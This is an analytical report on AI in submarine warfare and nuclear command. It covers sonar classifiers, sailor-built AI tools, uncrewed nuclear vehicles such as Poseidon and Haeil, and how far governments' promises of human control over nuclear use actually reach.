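AI for sonar has reached trials, though the best recent example was tested with helicopters, not aboard a submarine. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) describes Lockheed Martin's SensorMAX, which the Navy tried near Hawaii in July. Helicopters dropped floating microphones, and the software helped their crews identify the sounds picked up. When there was a new sound, operators on the ground labelled it, retrained the model and sent a small update back to the helicopter. Lockheed says each retraining takes under five minutes and that a crew can follow eight microphones at once, twice as many as before, but its account does not include an error rate.

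A submarine on patrol can't use that method because it keeps radio silence, but its crew faces the same large volume of data. GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy’s Future Fleet Hinges on Autonomy, Agility* reports that the American submarine force's acoustic analysis is becoming more data-heavy. It also quotes the hope that AI will become a tool that "enhances — not replaces" sailors' decisions.

Classification affects everything that comes after it, starting with tracking. Passive sonar gives the direction of a ship but not its distance. If the ship crosses the line of sight at speed v and distance r, its bearing changes at the rate:

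ω = v / r

A ship 5 kilometres away crossing the submarine's line of sight at 5 metres per second changes bearing by 3.4 degrees a minute, and so does a ship 10 kilometres away crossing at 10 metres per second. The submarine can tell them apart by manoeuvring. If its own movement adds 3 metres per second across the line of sight, the rate rises to 5.5 degrees a minute for the near ship and 4.5 for the far one. Until then, the operator or the computer may have to assume a likely speed, and the type of ship is an obvious basis for the assumption. Misidentifying the type can therefore put a ship at twice its real distance, and a torpedo aimed using that distance may miss.

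For ballistic missiles, the submarine's computers combine target data from shore with the submarine's position, so the software does not need to select targets.

### Project Silent Edge

Some of the newest AI work in the American submarine force comes from its own sailors. In August 2026, Submarine Force Atlantic (2026) named five winners of its first Project Silent Edge challenge, which asked sailors to use generative AI to cut paperwork, automate technical tracking and improve readiness for undersea warfare.

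One winner, Petty Officer Mathew Perez, is a sonar technician in one of the two crews of the missile submarine USS West Virginia. He built a model that uses naval weather messages to predict what the announcement calls "Regional Submarine Signal Noise". This presumably includes background noise in the sea, which rises with wind and waves and makes a submarine harder to hear.

A forecast like that could influence where a captain goes and how fast. In the simplest case, where sound spreads evenly in all directions, its level falls by 20 × log₁₀(r) decibels at distance r, so doubling the distance lowers it by about six decibels. If the program predicted six decibels too much background noise, an enemy could hear the boat from about 10 kilometres away when the captain thought the limit was 5. Submarine Force Atlantic has not published the model's accuracy or reported that any crew uses it on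 patrol.

The other winning tools are more administrative. Senior Chief Jonathan Ashton's tool compares the reactor maintenance schedule with the plant's current condition to catch conflicts. Petty Officer Richard Abbuhl automated the sorting and routing of technical change checklists. Both belong to the crew of the attack submarine Oklahoma, which the Navy has not yet commissioned. The two winners ashore built tools for auditing instructors' qualifications and analysing a financial report.

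Ljulj, Štambuk and Slapničar, in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Naval Capability Development*, found a similar pattern in naval design and project management, where AI was first used for procurement, scheduling and cost estimates because the risk was relatively low. Administrative software can still introduce risk, because a program that moves a pump's inspection to next week has made a small engineering decision, even if the Navy calls it scheduling.

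Submarine Force Atlantic says it and its Pacific counterpart will jointly issue guidance on adopting AI. This guidance could matter more than the prizes, because a sailor who builds a useful tool alone may leave the boat before anyone else understands it.

### A language model for the engine room

In *Optimizing Reactor Plant Maintenance*, Greenbaum and Freschi, two lieutenants who served in the reactor departments of aircraft carriers, propose running language models aboard ship. The models would have 1 to 10 billion parameters, small enough to run on one powerful workstation with no outside connection. A sailor diagnosing a noisy coolant pump currently spends hours searching manuals and old records, and sends vibration data off the ship for contractors to analyse. A missile submarine on patrol cannot send that data, so it may have more to gain than a carrier.

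The system would split the manuals and maintenance records into short passages and index them by meaning. The sailor would describe the symptoms in ordinary language. Using a method called retrieval-augmented generation, the system would find the relevant passages and give them to the model, which would write a diagnosis and a repair plan, including the parts needed and the valves and switches to shut off first. The sailor would check each cited page in a window beside the answer.

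Retrieval makes a model less likely to invent answers, but Greenbaum and Freschi go too far in claiming that the retrieval system would work "without the danger of hallucinations". The search can return the page for a different pump, or the model can misread the right page. A plan that omits one valve could send steam into a compartment where somebody is working. They plan for errors themselves, since they want the system to stay advisory, with a certification framework that keeps a person in the loop.

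The library would be updated every month except under the strictest radio silence. Missile submarines keep that silence, so their crews would have to work from the library they sailed with. That should be fine for most repairs, because a pump changes much less in three months than an enemy's tactics do.

It is harder to tell whether sailors would keep learning the plant. Greenbaum and Freschi expect the tool to speed up learning by removing tedious searches. It could, but a technician who has never searched the manuals unaided may be slow when the workstation fails. Greenbaum and Freschi propose testing the system at the Navy's reactor training sites before sending it to the fleet. It would be useful to switch it off halfway through a repair during those tests.

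### Reports from China and American "Super Intelligence"

Several writers have said that China plans to give AI a role in command aboard nuclear submarines. The claim comes largely from a 2018 South China Morning Post article, which relied on an unnamed scientist. He described an aid that would help commanding officers assess the situation and reduce their mental burden. Such a plan is plausible, since commanders in every large navy face the same burden, but one anonymous interview about a plan does not show that China built the system or installed it.

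Later reports concern AI for finding submarines. Peck mentions Chinese media claims from 2025 that researchers had developed AI for anti-submarine warfare, which evaluates data from floating microphones along with water temperature and salinity. These claims are not evidence of a program that advises a submarine's captain, let alone one with any role in a nuclear launch.

American documents now need careful reading too, because the phrase "Super Intelligence" on its own might suggest a machine in command. After an order from President Trump in September 2026, the Navy told commands in a memo to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy seeks 'Super Intelligence' concepts for SSN(X) layout* (2026). On 30 October the Navy announced that it planned to ask companies for ideas on using "Super Intelligence" to help decide where equipment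 goes inside the hull of its next attack submarine.

### A false label and a missed message

In a hypothetical case, a missile submarine is moving slowly at 1:40 in the morning, with a wire near the surface to receive a message due at 2:00. The sonar picks up faint propeller noise. A classifier labels it "warship", and the operator, who can hear very little, passes the label on. The captain takes the boat deep, where the wire can't receive messages, and runs for six hours.

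The ship was a trawler. At 2:00 the staff ashore broadcast a warning that a fishing fleet had moved into the area, which would have explained the noise. They repeated the warning every two hours, but the boat was too deep to receive it at 4:00 and 6:00, and nobody ashore knew that it had missed those broadcasts.

How likely was the label to be right? Suppose the boat meets ten ships a day for 90 days, and one in 50 is a warship. That makes 18 warships and 882 others. The developers can choose between two settings:

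| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Warships it labels correctly | 90% | 80% |
| Other ships it labels "warship" | 5% | 1% |
| Warships missed per patrol | 2 | 4 |
| False alarms per patrol | 44 | 9 |
| Chance that a "warship" label is right | 27% | 62% |
| Time out of contact because of false alarms | 11 days | 2 days |

On the sensitive setting, only about 27% of warnings are real, even though the program classifies about 95% of all ships correctly. The captain may still be right to run. If running always prevents detection, he should do it whenever detection would be more than 3.7 times as bad as six hours without messages (1 divided by 0.27). That is an easy choice on a quiet patrol, but it may be the wrong one in a crisis, when the message at 2:00 could be a launch order or a change to one.

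The classifier could not steer the boat or use the radio, and a human was in the loop at every step. But the captain thought he had to choose between risking an encounter with a warship and accepting a late message, and he believed there was a warship because of the classifier's output. The engineer who chose the sensitive setting, perhaps years earlier and thinking only about detection, therefore also added nine days to the time that the president or prime minister could not reach the boat.

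A better display could help even if the classifier stayed the same. It could show how often "warship" labels have proved wrong in these waters, list "trawler" as the next most likely label, and give the time of the next broadcast. The captain might then turn away slowly at the same depth, keep the wire working for another 20 minutes and learn about the fishing fleet. If the contact really were a warship, however, it might detect the submarine during those 20 minutes.

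## Armed underwater vehicles without a crew

The captain who ran from a trawler acted on a wrong label, but he and his crew could have questioned it. An uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) has nobody aboard to do that. Its owners steer it remotely or leave it to its software, and when communications are cut, only the software can control it. Russia and North Korea claim to have nuclear-armed UUVs. Western navies have published more about their conventional ones, which give a better idea of what the technology can do.

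### What is known about Poseidon

Russia designed Poseidon, which is about 24 metres long, to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean and explode it off an enemy coast. The vehicle became public in 2015, when Russian state-run media aired footage of a classified briefing slide, according to the Centre for Air Power Studies, an Indian research institute. Vladimir Putin officially announced it in March 2018.

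A small nuclear reactor powers Poseidon. An ordinary torpedo uses up its fuel or battery within minutes, but a reactor could in principle run for months, so fuel doesn't set a similar limit on Poseidon's mission. In late October 2025 Putin claimed a successful test in which a submarine launched Poseidon with a booster engine and the reactor then started and ran "for a certain period of time" (Nilsen, 2026, *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*). If this is true, the reactor can start in the water, but the test doesn't establish that Poseidon can cross an ocean, navigate or explode on arrival. In July 2026 Putin said Russia was still working to finish the project and put the weapon on combat duty, according to the Russian state media report *俄社会组织：“波塞冬”潜航器载具“哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇即将列装海军部队* (Sputnik, 2026).

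Outsiders have published figures for Poseidon's performance, but nobody has publicly measured it. Lemmer, in *Poseidon*, a 2022 briefing from the Hertie School in Berlin, gives a likely speed of 70 knots, a depth of up to 1,000 metres and a practically unlimited range. Nilsen gives a reported range of 10,000 kilometres. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Coastal city-destroying nuclear-powered and -armed Russian torpedo resembles autonomous unmanned submarine* (2021) relayed a speed of 115 miles per hour, or about 100 knots. Many of these numbers probably go back to the same Russian leaks, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are correct. According to Honrada, in *AT* (the Asia Times), most specialists think the weapon exists but find its claimed abilities hard to check.

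Estimates of the yield of Poseidon's warhead differ by a factor of 50. 19FortyFive (2021) gives up to two megatons, as does Lemmer, who allows that it could be larger. Military & Aerospace Electronics relayed a figure of 100 megatons. Two megatons is more plausible. National Security Journal and others describe a weapon for destroying American cities, which would not need an enormous yield. A 100-megaton warhead would also be heavy. The Soviet Union designed a bomb of that size, which it tested at about half the yield, and it weighed around 27 tonnes. A similar warhead would take up more than a quarter of Poseidon's reported 100 tons, leaving less for the reactor and its shielding.

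In 2022 a Russian state television anchor said a Poseidon strike could drown Britain under a 500-metre wave. A rough calculation rules this out. The energy in each square metre of a wave of height H is about:

E = ρgH²/8

Here ρ is the density of seawater and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 500-metre wave has about 3 × 10⁸ joules of energy per square metre. Two megatons is 8.4 × 10¹⁵ joules, so even if all of it went into the wave, the wave could cover only about 27 square kilometres. A hundred megatons would cover about 1,330 square kilometres, less than the area of Greater London. In practice, only a small share of an underwater explosion's energy goes into waves. Blast and radioactive contamination around a harbour would be more realistic dangers, and the damage could still be severe.

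### The submarines that carry it

The submarine Belgorod has taken Poseidon into Arctic waters for tests. According to TASS, as relayed by National Security Journal, the submarine's crew also completed tests with models of the weapon.

Khabarovsk is the first of a class designed for Poseidon. Its hull is based on that of the Borei missile submarine but lacks the section for ballistic missiles. Construction began in July 2014, and the boat was due to enter service in 2020 but was not launched until 1 November 2025. Several Russian military blogs reported that it first put to sea on 17 August 2026, for trials in the White Sea, but Nilsen found no official confirmation from the shipyard or state media. On 30 October Vladimir Maltsev, who leads a Russian movement of navy supporters, said the boat was about to join the fleet, though he was not speaking for the navy.

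Khabarovsk can reportedly carry six Poseidons. TASS has reported plans for at least 30 on four submarines. Four boats with six each would carry 24, so the rest could be spares or test vehicles, or the reports could be wrong. Construction of a second Khabarovsk-class boat, Orenburg, began in 2025, but it is not known whether work on the third has started.

### From release to detonation

Releasing the vehicle would presumably require an order from the Russian president and a crew on the carrier to carry it out. That crew could refuse. Russia hasn't published how many people must take part or whether they need a code from Moscow. But release is the only stage at which public information indicates that a person could intervene.

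Political control might even be better at this stage than on an ordinary missile submarine. Poseidon has a range of 10,000 kilometres, so its carrier, Khabarovsk, would not need to be close to the United States. It could stay near Russia, where other ships could protect it, and come up for messages more often.

After release, Poseidon has to navigate. It would take about 3.2 days to cover 10,000 kilometres at 70 knots, and more than three weeks at a quieter 10 knots. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) says it is unclear whether the vehicle would follow a programmed route or could detect obstacles and steer around them. A programmed route is simpler, but Poseidon might hit a seamount missing from the chart, as two crewed American submarines did.

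An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes a combination of remote communications and onboard automation. But BASIC, a British think tank, argues that a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo would have to rely on autonomous targeting and reactor control, because undersea links carry too little data at such ranges. Both could be right, because a link too slow for steering could still carry a short command to stop.

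The vehicle would have to rise to receive it, though. Russia's 82-hertz transmitter is the best candidate for sending it, but the signal would lose about 310 decibels on the way down to 1,000 metres, a factor of 10³¹ in power, compared with 31 decibels at 100 metres. Poseidon could therefore rise once a day, slow down, trail a long antenna and listen for a signal. Each time, it would lose some protection, because its main defence is running deeper and faster than its pursuers. There is no public evidence that it does this.

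19FortyFive suggests that Poseidon could also lie on the seabed until Russia needed it for retaliation, and Covert Shores' *Killing KANYON* mentions a seabed-launched version called Skif. Neither source shows that a Poseidon has ever waited on station with a live warhead.

If one did, its designers would have to decide what it should do when it receives no orders. It could wait for an order to attack, but an enemy could then prevent the attack by destroying the transmitters. Or it could attack unless it kept receiving orders to hold. Suppose Moscow sends a hold order every day, and the vehicle receives 99.9% of them. If a single missed order triggers an attack, the chance of a mistaken attack within a year is about 31%. If it takes three missed orders in a row, the chance falls to about 4 in 10 million, provided the misses are independent. But a broken receiver misses every order. If receivers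 break in 2% of vehicles each year, the annual risk of a mistaken attack stays near 2% per vehicle unless the vehicle can detect the fault.

The ability to recall the vehicle would be useful at either stage, but no public evidence shows that Poseidon has it. Hruby and Miller describe a proposal by Jessica Cox and Heather Williams to ban or limit fully autonomous nuclear weapons that nobody can recall or redirect in a crisis. They think this proposal may deserve consideration later, but that a ban on full autonomy is more prudent for now and probably easier to verify. Inspectors would struggle to verify either rule, because a recall function and a targeting program are both software inside a sealed vehicle.

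Russia might not want a recall function. The Bulletin lists hacking among Poseidon's risks, and a vehicle that accepts a stop command is easier to hack than one that accepts no commands. An enemy who stole the code could call off the retaliation. After a recall, someone would also have to collect a running reactor and a warhead, or abandon them on the seabed.

The last stage is detonation. Hruby and Miller think Poseidon probably has a preset detonation point, because such a large warhead does not need precise aim. If so, the software does not choose a target and only has to work out the vehicle's position, which is hard after thousands of kilometres without satellite navigation.

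Russian officials have also presented Poseidon as a weapon against aircraft carrier groups, and Maltsev repeated the claim about ship formations. A carrier moving at 30 knots could be more than 4,000 kilometres away after 77 hours, so a target point chosen at release would be useless. Poseidon would need fresh information from outside or software that could recognise a carrier group by itself. At 70 knots, its own sonar would probably detect very little over the noise of the water rushing past. Attacking a port is therefore a simpler and more credible role, and it needs less autonomy.

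Hruby and Miller conclude, without being able to verify it, that Poseidon is probably semi-autonomous. This mostly means that the vehicle cannot do everything on their list for full autonomy, such as identifying targets, loitering and returning home. It can still be just as far outside human control as a fully autonomous vehicle. If Poseidon follows a fixed route to a fixed point and receives no messages on the way, no human is in or on the loop.

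### Could Perimeter control it?

In a 2022 article for *Proceedings*, the US Naval Institute's magazine, Thomas Siu suggested that Poseidon could become a semi-autonomous part of Perimeter, the Soviet-built system for sending a launch order after an attack on the leadership. In Honrada's summary, Poseidons would already be patrolling the Atlantic and Pacific. If Perimeter lost contact with Moscow and its sensors detected a nuclear attack, it could direct the Poseidons at American ports.

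Poseidon makes some strategic sense. Russia seems to intend it for retaliation, when arriving days late hardly matters, and has long worried that American missile defences could stop the missiles that survived a first strike. Hruby and Miller grant that a weapon able to evade defences could make a state more confident in its ability to retaliate.

The connection between Poseidon and Perimeter is much less plausible. Like a deep submarine, a Poseidon at 1,000 metres would not receive the signal from Perimeter's command rockets. A surviving shore station or aircraft would have to repeat the order for hours or days, until every vehicle had risen close enough to the surface to receive it. Russia would also have to leave vehicles carrying reactors and warheads unattended at sea in peacetime, where they could break down or the United States could try to recover one. There is no public evidence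 of such patrols.

In a more conventional arrangement, a Perimeter order would go to Khabarovsk, whose crew would then release the weapons. This would need no new link to the vehicles. It would also keep people involved at two points if officers in a bunker still have to approve the order, as a former Soviet colonel said they did. Siu's version would remove the crew's role, but it is best treated as a possible design because nothing public shows that Russia has built it.

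### Haeil

North Korea announced a smaller nuclear-armed vehicle, Haeil ("tsunami"), in March 2023. Its state news agency, KCNA, said one had cruised for more than 59 hours at depths of 80 to 150 metres before exploding a test warhead in a bay that represented an enemy port. In April KCNA said a second version had covered a simulated 1,000 kilometres in about 71 hours. That is an average of under 8 knots, about a ninth of Poseidon's reported speed.

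South Korea's military said it had seen signs that North Korea was testing an underwater vehicle, but it judged that the work was at an early stage and that the North's claims were probably exaggerated or invented. KCNA's photographs of a vehicle and of an explosion don't show how far the vehicle travelled or whether a nuclear warhead would fit and work.

Without correction, a 2-knot current across Haeil's path would push it about 260 kilometres off course in 71 hours. The vehicle would need good inertial navigation or would have to come up for satellite fixes, when an enemy might see it. It would also be so slow that almost any warship that found it could catch it.

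KCNA said North Korea could launch Haeil from a coast or port, or tow it out behind a ship. The people launching it could therefore be in contact with Pyongyang until they release it. North Korea has published nothing about control after release. No evidence links the "automatic" strike in its nuclear law to Haeil.

### What Excalibur has done

Britain's XV Excalibur is a 12-metre uncrewed submarine displacing 19 tonnes. MSubs, a company in Plymouth, built it for the Royal Navy as a test vessel. In *Atlantic Bastion plans advancing*, published in December 2025, the UK government said one aim was to build trust in autonomy.

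In July 2025 operators in Australia controlled Excalibur while it was in British waters, more than 10,000 miles away. The Royal Navy (2025) said the trial had tested communication with the vessel while it was submerged. According to The Maritime Executive's *AUKUS Partners Test-Fire Torpedo From Drone Submarine off Scotland* (2026), the method used to reach it is not public. Satellites and cables routinely carry signals that far, but sending them through water is harder, so the operators probably needed a mast, a buoy or an acoustic relay. The trial doesn't show that they could have kept control while Excalibur hid from an enemy.

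At the same exercise, Australia, Britain, the United States and Japan worked on using underwater sound to send a UUV its tasks, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025). Sending tasks suits a slow link better than steering the vehicle remotely, because people can send a short instruction and let the vehicle work out the details.

On 13 September 2026 Excalibur fired a Mk 48, the American navy's standard heavyweight torpedo, at a test range in northwest Scotland. The US Navy called it an "exercise" torpedo, a type that carries no explosive warhead. According to Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026), this was the first torpedo that either Britain or the United States had launched from an uncrewed underwater vessel.

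TechRadar's *US, UK Navy launch heavyweight torpedo from unmanned vessel* reports that preparation took seven months from the project's approval. Excalibur has no torpedo tubes, and the 5.8-metre torpedo was too long for the payload bay, so engineers hung it in a cradle beneath the hull. Military Times' *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible* (2026) quotes the US Navy as saying the launch had validated "the mechanical, electrical, and software integration" of the weapon with the vessel.

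Published accounts do not show that software chose a target or ordered the shot. The Maritime Executive reports that the torpedo was fired remotely, which would mean a person gave the command. *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements*, from Shephard Media, mentions a specialist management system to fire and control the torpedo, but such a system could pass on a human order. The trial showed that a small uncrewed vessel can release a heavy weapon, but finding an enemy, identifying it and deciding to shoot are separate problems.

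Removing the crew also changes how people control the torpedo after launch. A Mk 48 can trail a wire back to the submarine that fired it, and the crew can steer the torpedo through the wire if it is heading for the wrong ship. If Excalibur fires the torpedo, the wire leads to a computer, and an officer ashore can steer the torpedo only while Excalibur is in contact with shore. Otherwise, Excalibur's software decides whether to steer the torpedo away, or the torpedo homes in on whatever its sonar finds.

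The next trial, Project Cutlass, should reveal more about this. It will use the Dive-XL, an uncrewed vehicle made by the American company Anduril, to examine command and control, tactical use and the fitting of weapons. GeekWeek's *To pierwszy taki test* describes Australia's Ghost Shark as a military version of the same vehicle, so any arrangement that works in Cutlass could spread quickly to a second navy.

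Boeing's much larger Orca, which the US Navy is developing, can stay at sea longer. It recharges its batteries with a diesel generator, which needs air, so on a long mission it has to come near the surface, where the Navy has a chance to send it new orders. Poseidon has a nuclear reactor, which needs no air, so it doesn't have to come up to recharge. Better navigation removes another reason to come up. Excalibur has carried an optical atomic clock that the UK government says reduces the need for external signals and lets a submarine stay down longer. Staying down helps a vessel hide, but it also lengthens the time during which nobody can order it to stop.

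Some designs would also let the vehicle choose its target. BASIC describes a Chinese concept for a nuclear-powered torpedo with a conventional warhead and a range of 10,000 kilometres. The project's leader has spoken of sending swarms of these torpedoes to recognise and attack ships in enemy bases. So far the researchers have announced only a conceptual design.

### Three days without a recall

A ballistic missile also cannot be called back, and people have lived with that for more than 60 years. But more can change between the last human decision and the explosion when the weapon is an uncrewed underwater vehicle.

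| Weapon | Last human decision | Time until the effect | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine-launched ballistic missile | Launch | About 15 to 30 minutes | No |
| Wire-guided torpedo, fired by a crew from 10 km | Steering, while the wire holds | 6.5 minutes at 50 knots if the wire breaks at once, otherwise less | Yes, while the wire holds |
| Poseidon, 10,000 km at 70 knots | Release, as far as is known | 3.2 days | None known |
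| Poseidon, 10,000 km at 10 knots | Release, as far as is known | 22.5 days | None known |
| Poseidon waiting on the seabed | Release, unless it needs an attack order | Possibly months | None known |
| Haeil, using North Korea's figures | Release, as far as is known | About 3 days | None known |

If a Russian crew released a Poseidon on a valid order at noon on Monday, and the Russian and American governments agreed to a ceasefire on Wednesday, the vehicle would still reach an American harbour and explode at about five on Thursday afternoon. A president who launches a missile has almost no time to reconsider, so a recall function would seldom help. With Poseidon, there would be three days to reconsider, but nobody could recall the vehicle.

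Russia could warn the Americans and tell them the weapon's route. They would then have time to evacuate the harbour and perhaps to intercept the weapon, though Honrada notes that the US Navy retired its long-range nuclear anti-submarine missile, Subroc, and cancelled the replacement. Russia's leaders would also have to admit to an enemy that they had lost control of a nuclear weapon, and the Americans would have to believe them.

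One advantage of Poseidon's slowness is that a weapon that takes days to arrive does not have to leave within minutes, so Russian leaders could keep it aboard Khabarovsk until they were sure what had happened. But an enemy might sink the submarine first, so the more Russia fears for its submarines, the stronger its reason to release the weapons early. Once the weapons are in the water, the crew can no longer prevent an attack by refusing to release them.

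## Government promises of human control and what they cover

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear states, four of which have publicly promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use. The exception is Russia, which has both Perimeter and Poseidon. The four promises cover different decisions, and none deals with a submarine that has lost contact.

### The American promises

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep "a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. Two former officials, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, described the promise's origin in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. McGuire suggested in mid-2021 that the government rule out AI for nuclear decisions, and he remembers Pentagon officials finding the idea weird. He thinks it got into the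 review almost because they had more important things to argue about.

The sentence covers much more than the launch order. "Informing" includes the warnings and intelligence that reach the president, "executing" includes what the crew does with the order, and "terminate" means a person must also be involved in stopping the use of nuclear weapons. But the review doesn't define "critical" or specify which human must be involved.

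McGuire reads the promise more narrowly. He calls "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) a garbled version of the policy, since he wants AI throughout the warning and communication systems and would reserve only the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. He expects leaders to delegate decisions once nuclear weapons have been launched, possibly some of them to AI. On his reading, the firm promise covers only the first use of nuclear weapons, but a missile submarine is most likely to be permanently cut off from its leaders after that.

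A posture review commits American officials only until a president replaces it, and nobody can enforce it in court. General Cotton repeated the promise in 2025, after the change of administration. By then, Congress had put something similar into law. The defence act for 2025 made it American policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that a person must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. A law is harder to undo than a review, but this one sets no penalty, so Congress would have to enforce it through hearings and budgets.

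The Pentagon also has a general rule for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If a weapon cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commanders intended, it must break off or get more input from an operator. Senior officials review some weapons before development and again before fielding, which gives the directive more practical force than the other American texts. But the Pentagon can rewrite it, and "appropriate" judgment does not always require a person to approve each attack.

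McGuire doubts that a flat ban on autonomous weapons would be workable for a military. He makes an exception for a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons, because they might add little to the missiles and crewed systems a country already has.

### Britain, France and China

In a 2022 paper for the UN, Britain, France and the United States jointly promised "human control and involvement" in every action critical to informing or carrying out "sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. The promise is political and has no means of enforcement.

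Britain could keep this promise even after losing its government, because a letter of last resort is a sovereign decision that a prime minister has made in advance, and people would carry it out. It is harder to call this "control", because a dead prime minister cannot change the instruction.

Similar wording disappeared from the State Department's declaration on responsible military use of AI. The draft recommended human control over nuclear decisions as good practice, but according to Shanahan, the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

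On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Shanahan calls this an agreement. Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House, says the two governments put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting, which he wouldn't call an agreement. His description seems more accurate, since the sentence created no obligation that either side could enforce.

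It is also much narrower than the American promise of 2022, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information behind that decision or anything that follows it. The dialogue on AI that the two governments announced in September 2026 would be an obvious place to ask what each thinks the sentence covers.

### The vote at the United Nations

In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which Mexico proposed, the UN General Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies ensuring that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

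This text is the broadest because it covers whole systems as well as the launch decision. Its demand for human control also applies whether or not a system includes AI, so it would cover Perimeter. Its request for published policies applies only to systems that include AI, and Russia could answer that Perimeter contains no AI.

However, Mennesson and Harjani (2026) explain in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that the resolution is not legally binding and that governments still have to settle what counts as control and oversight. Switzerland voted in favour but told the committee that the text ignored what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

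The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

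Votes are poor evidence of how a state controls its nuclear weapons, and these states' votes do not show that they want machines to launch them. France, Britain and the United States voted against a resolution that quotes their own promises approvingly. Mennesson and Harjani report that the three objected because the text left out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. India's delegate said that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that governments had no common understanding of some of the concepts involved. An Indian member of parliament, Manish Tewari, repeated the principle at the UN on 19 October 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Pakistan complained that the resolution overlooked both the risks of AI outside nuclear command and the differences in how nuclear states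 run their systems.

Egypt's delegate sounded exasperated. He said that Mexico had scaled back its ambitions considerably in order to win over the nuclear states, but that they had rebuffed it anyway.

### What Russia has accepted

Russia reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for its president but has not made a comparable promise about AI. In the 2025 resolution, the General Assembly took note of statements by the other four recognised nuclear states but none by Russia. Russia voted against the resolution, arguing that the nuclear states should discuss the question among themselves first.

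Russia also opposed wording on AI in nuclear command at the treaty's 2026 review conference, where members try to agree on a joint document. InDepthNews reports that Russia was the only state to object to this wording in earlier drafts, and the final draft left it out. The conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that the United States insisted on a sentence about Iran's nuclear ambitions and Iran refused to accept it, so AI was not the main obstacle. Even if the two countries had settled that dispute, the document would not have mentioned AI in nuclear command.

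Russia has objected to where and when other governments raise the subject, but that does not amount to claiming a right to let machines decide. It could probably accept Biden and Xi's statement on human control without dismantling any of its systems. If officers in a bunker still approve a launch through Perimeter, a human controls the decision, though not necessarily one with the authority to make it under Russian law. Releasing a Poseidon on a president's order would also be consistent with the statement.

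In June 2026 the UN held its first meeting on military AI, a three-day "informal exchange" in Geneva (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). In October the United States said the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. At a review of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, 75 states called on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under full human control, ETV Bharat reported on 5 December. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended. None of these meetings placed a new obligation on a state with nuclear weapons.

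### Three tests

The first test case is the sonar classifier that mistook a trawler for a warship. Most of the promises do not apply to it, because its label informed the captain's decision to dive, not a president's decision to launch. A navy would probably not agree to treat every sonar label as a nuclear matter, although someone could argue that this one was critical to "executing" a presidential order, since the boat could not have received one for six hours. In any case, the operator and the captain both accepted the label, so the American promise of 2022 would have been kept all night, even while the president could not reach the boat.

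In the second test, a president has ordered a submarine to destroy a mobile missile launcher. A late message shows that the launcher has moved 20 kilometres, and software on board changes the aim point to a spot beside a town. A human has already decided to use a nuclear weapon, which satisfies the US-China statement. Under the broader American promise, a human should also approve the change, because it is critical to executing the decision. The crew can approve it but may know nothing about the town. The president could find out about the town, but the crew would have to break radio silence to ask for approval.

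Software also does more routine work on target data. As the boat moves, its computers recalculate each missile's path to the same aim point, and nobody could sensibly approve every recalculation. A workable rule would let software calculate how to reach an aim point but require a person with launch authority to choose that point. None of the promises includes such a rule. Vaddi, thinking 30 years ahead, describes a future in which a president approves one broad option and autonomous weapons already in the region then strike the targets it includes. He says no American nuclear weapon works this way today.

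The third test is an uncrewed nuclear vehicle that a crew has released on a valid order and that nobody can recall. If it is heading for a fixed target, most of the promises are satisfied at release, because a human decided to use it. The American promise is harder to satisfy because it includes the word "terminate". A president could decide to end the attack while the vehicle was still on its way, but no one could carry out that decision.

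If the vehicle instead waits on the seabed and attacks when hold orders stop arriving, its software decides when the war has begun. That would break the US-China statement on any reasonable reading, although a government might reply that its leader chose the rule in advance. Russia and North Korea, the only states known to claim such nuclear-armed vehicles, have not joined the statement.

| Promise | Whom it commits | Sonar label | New aim point | Released vehicle |
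|---|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | US officials, until a president changes it | Probably not covered, and people approved it anyway | Covered, but any person could approve | Kept at release; a later decision to stop could not be carried out |
| US defence act for 2025 | The US government, with no penalty | Not covered | Unclear | Kept if a person releases it |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon, through internal reviews | Covered only as part of a weapon | Covered; "appropriate" judgment required | Must break off or ask an operator if it cannot finish as intended |
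| British, French and US paper, 2022 | Three governments, politically | Probably not covered | Covered, but any person could approve | Doubtful, since nobody controls it after release |
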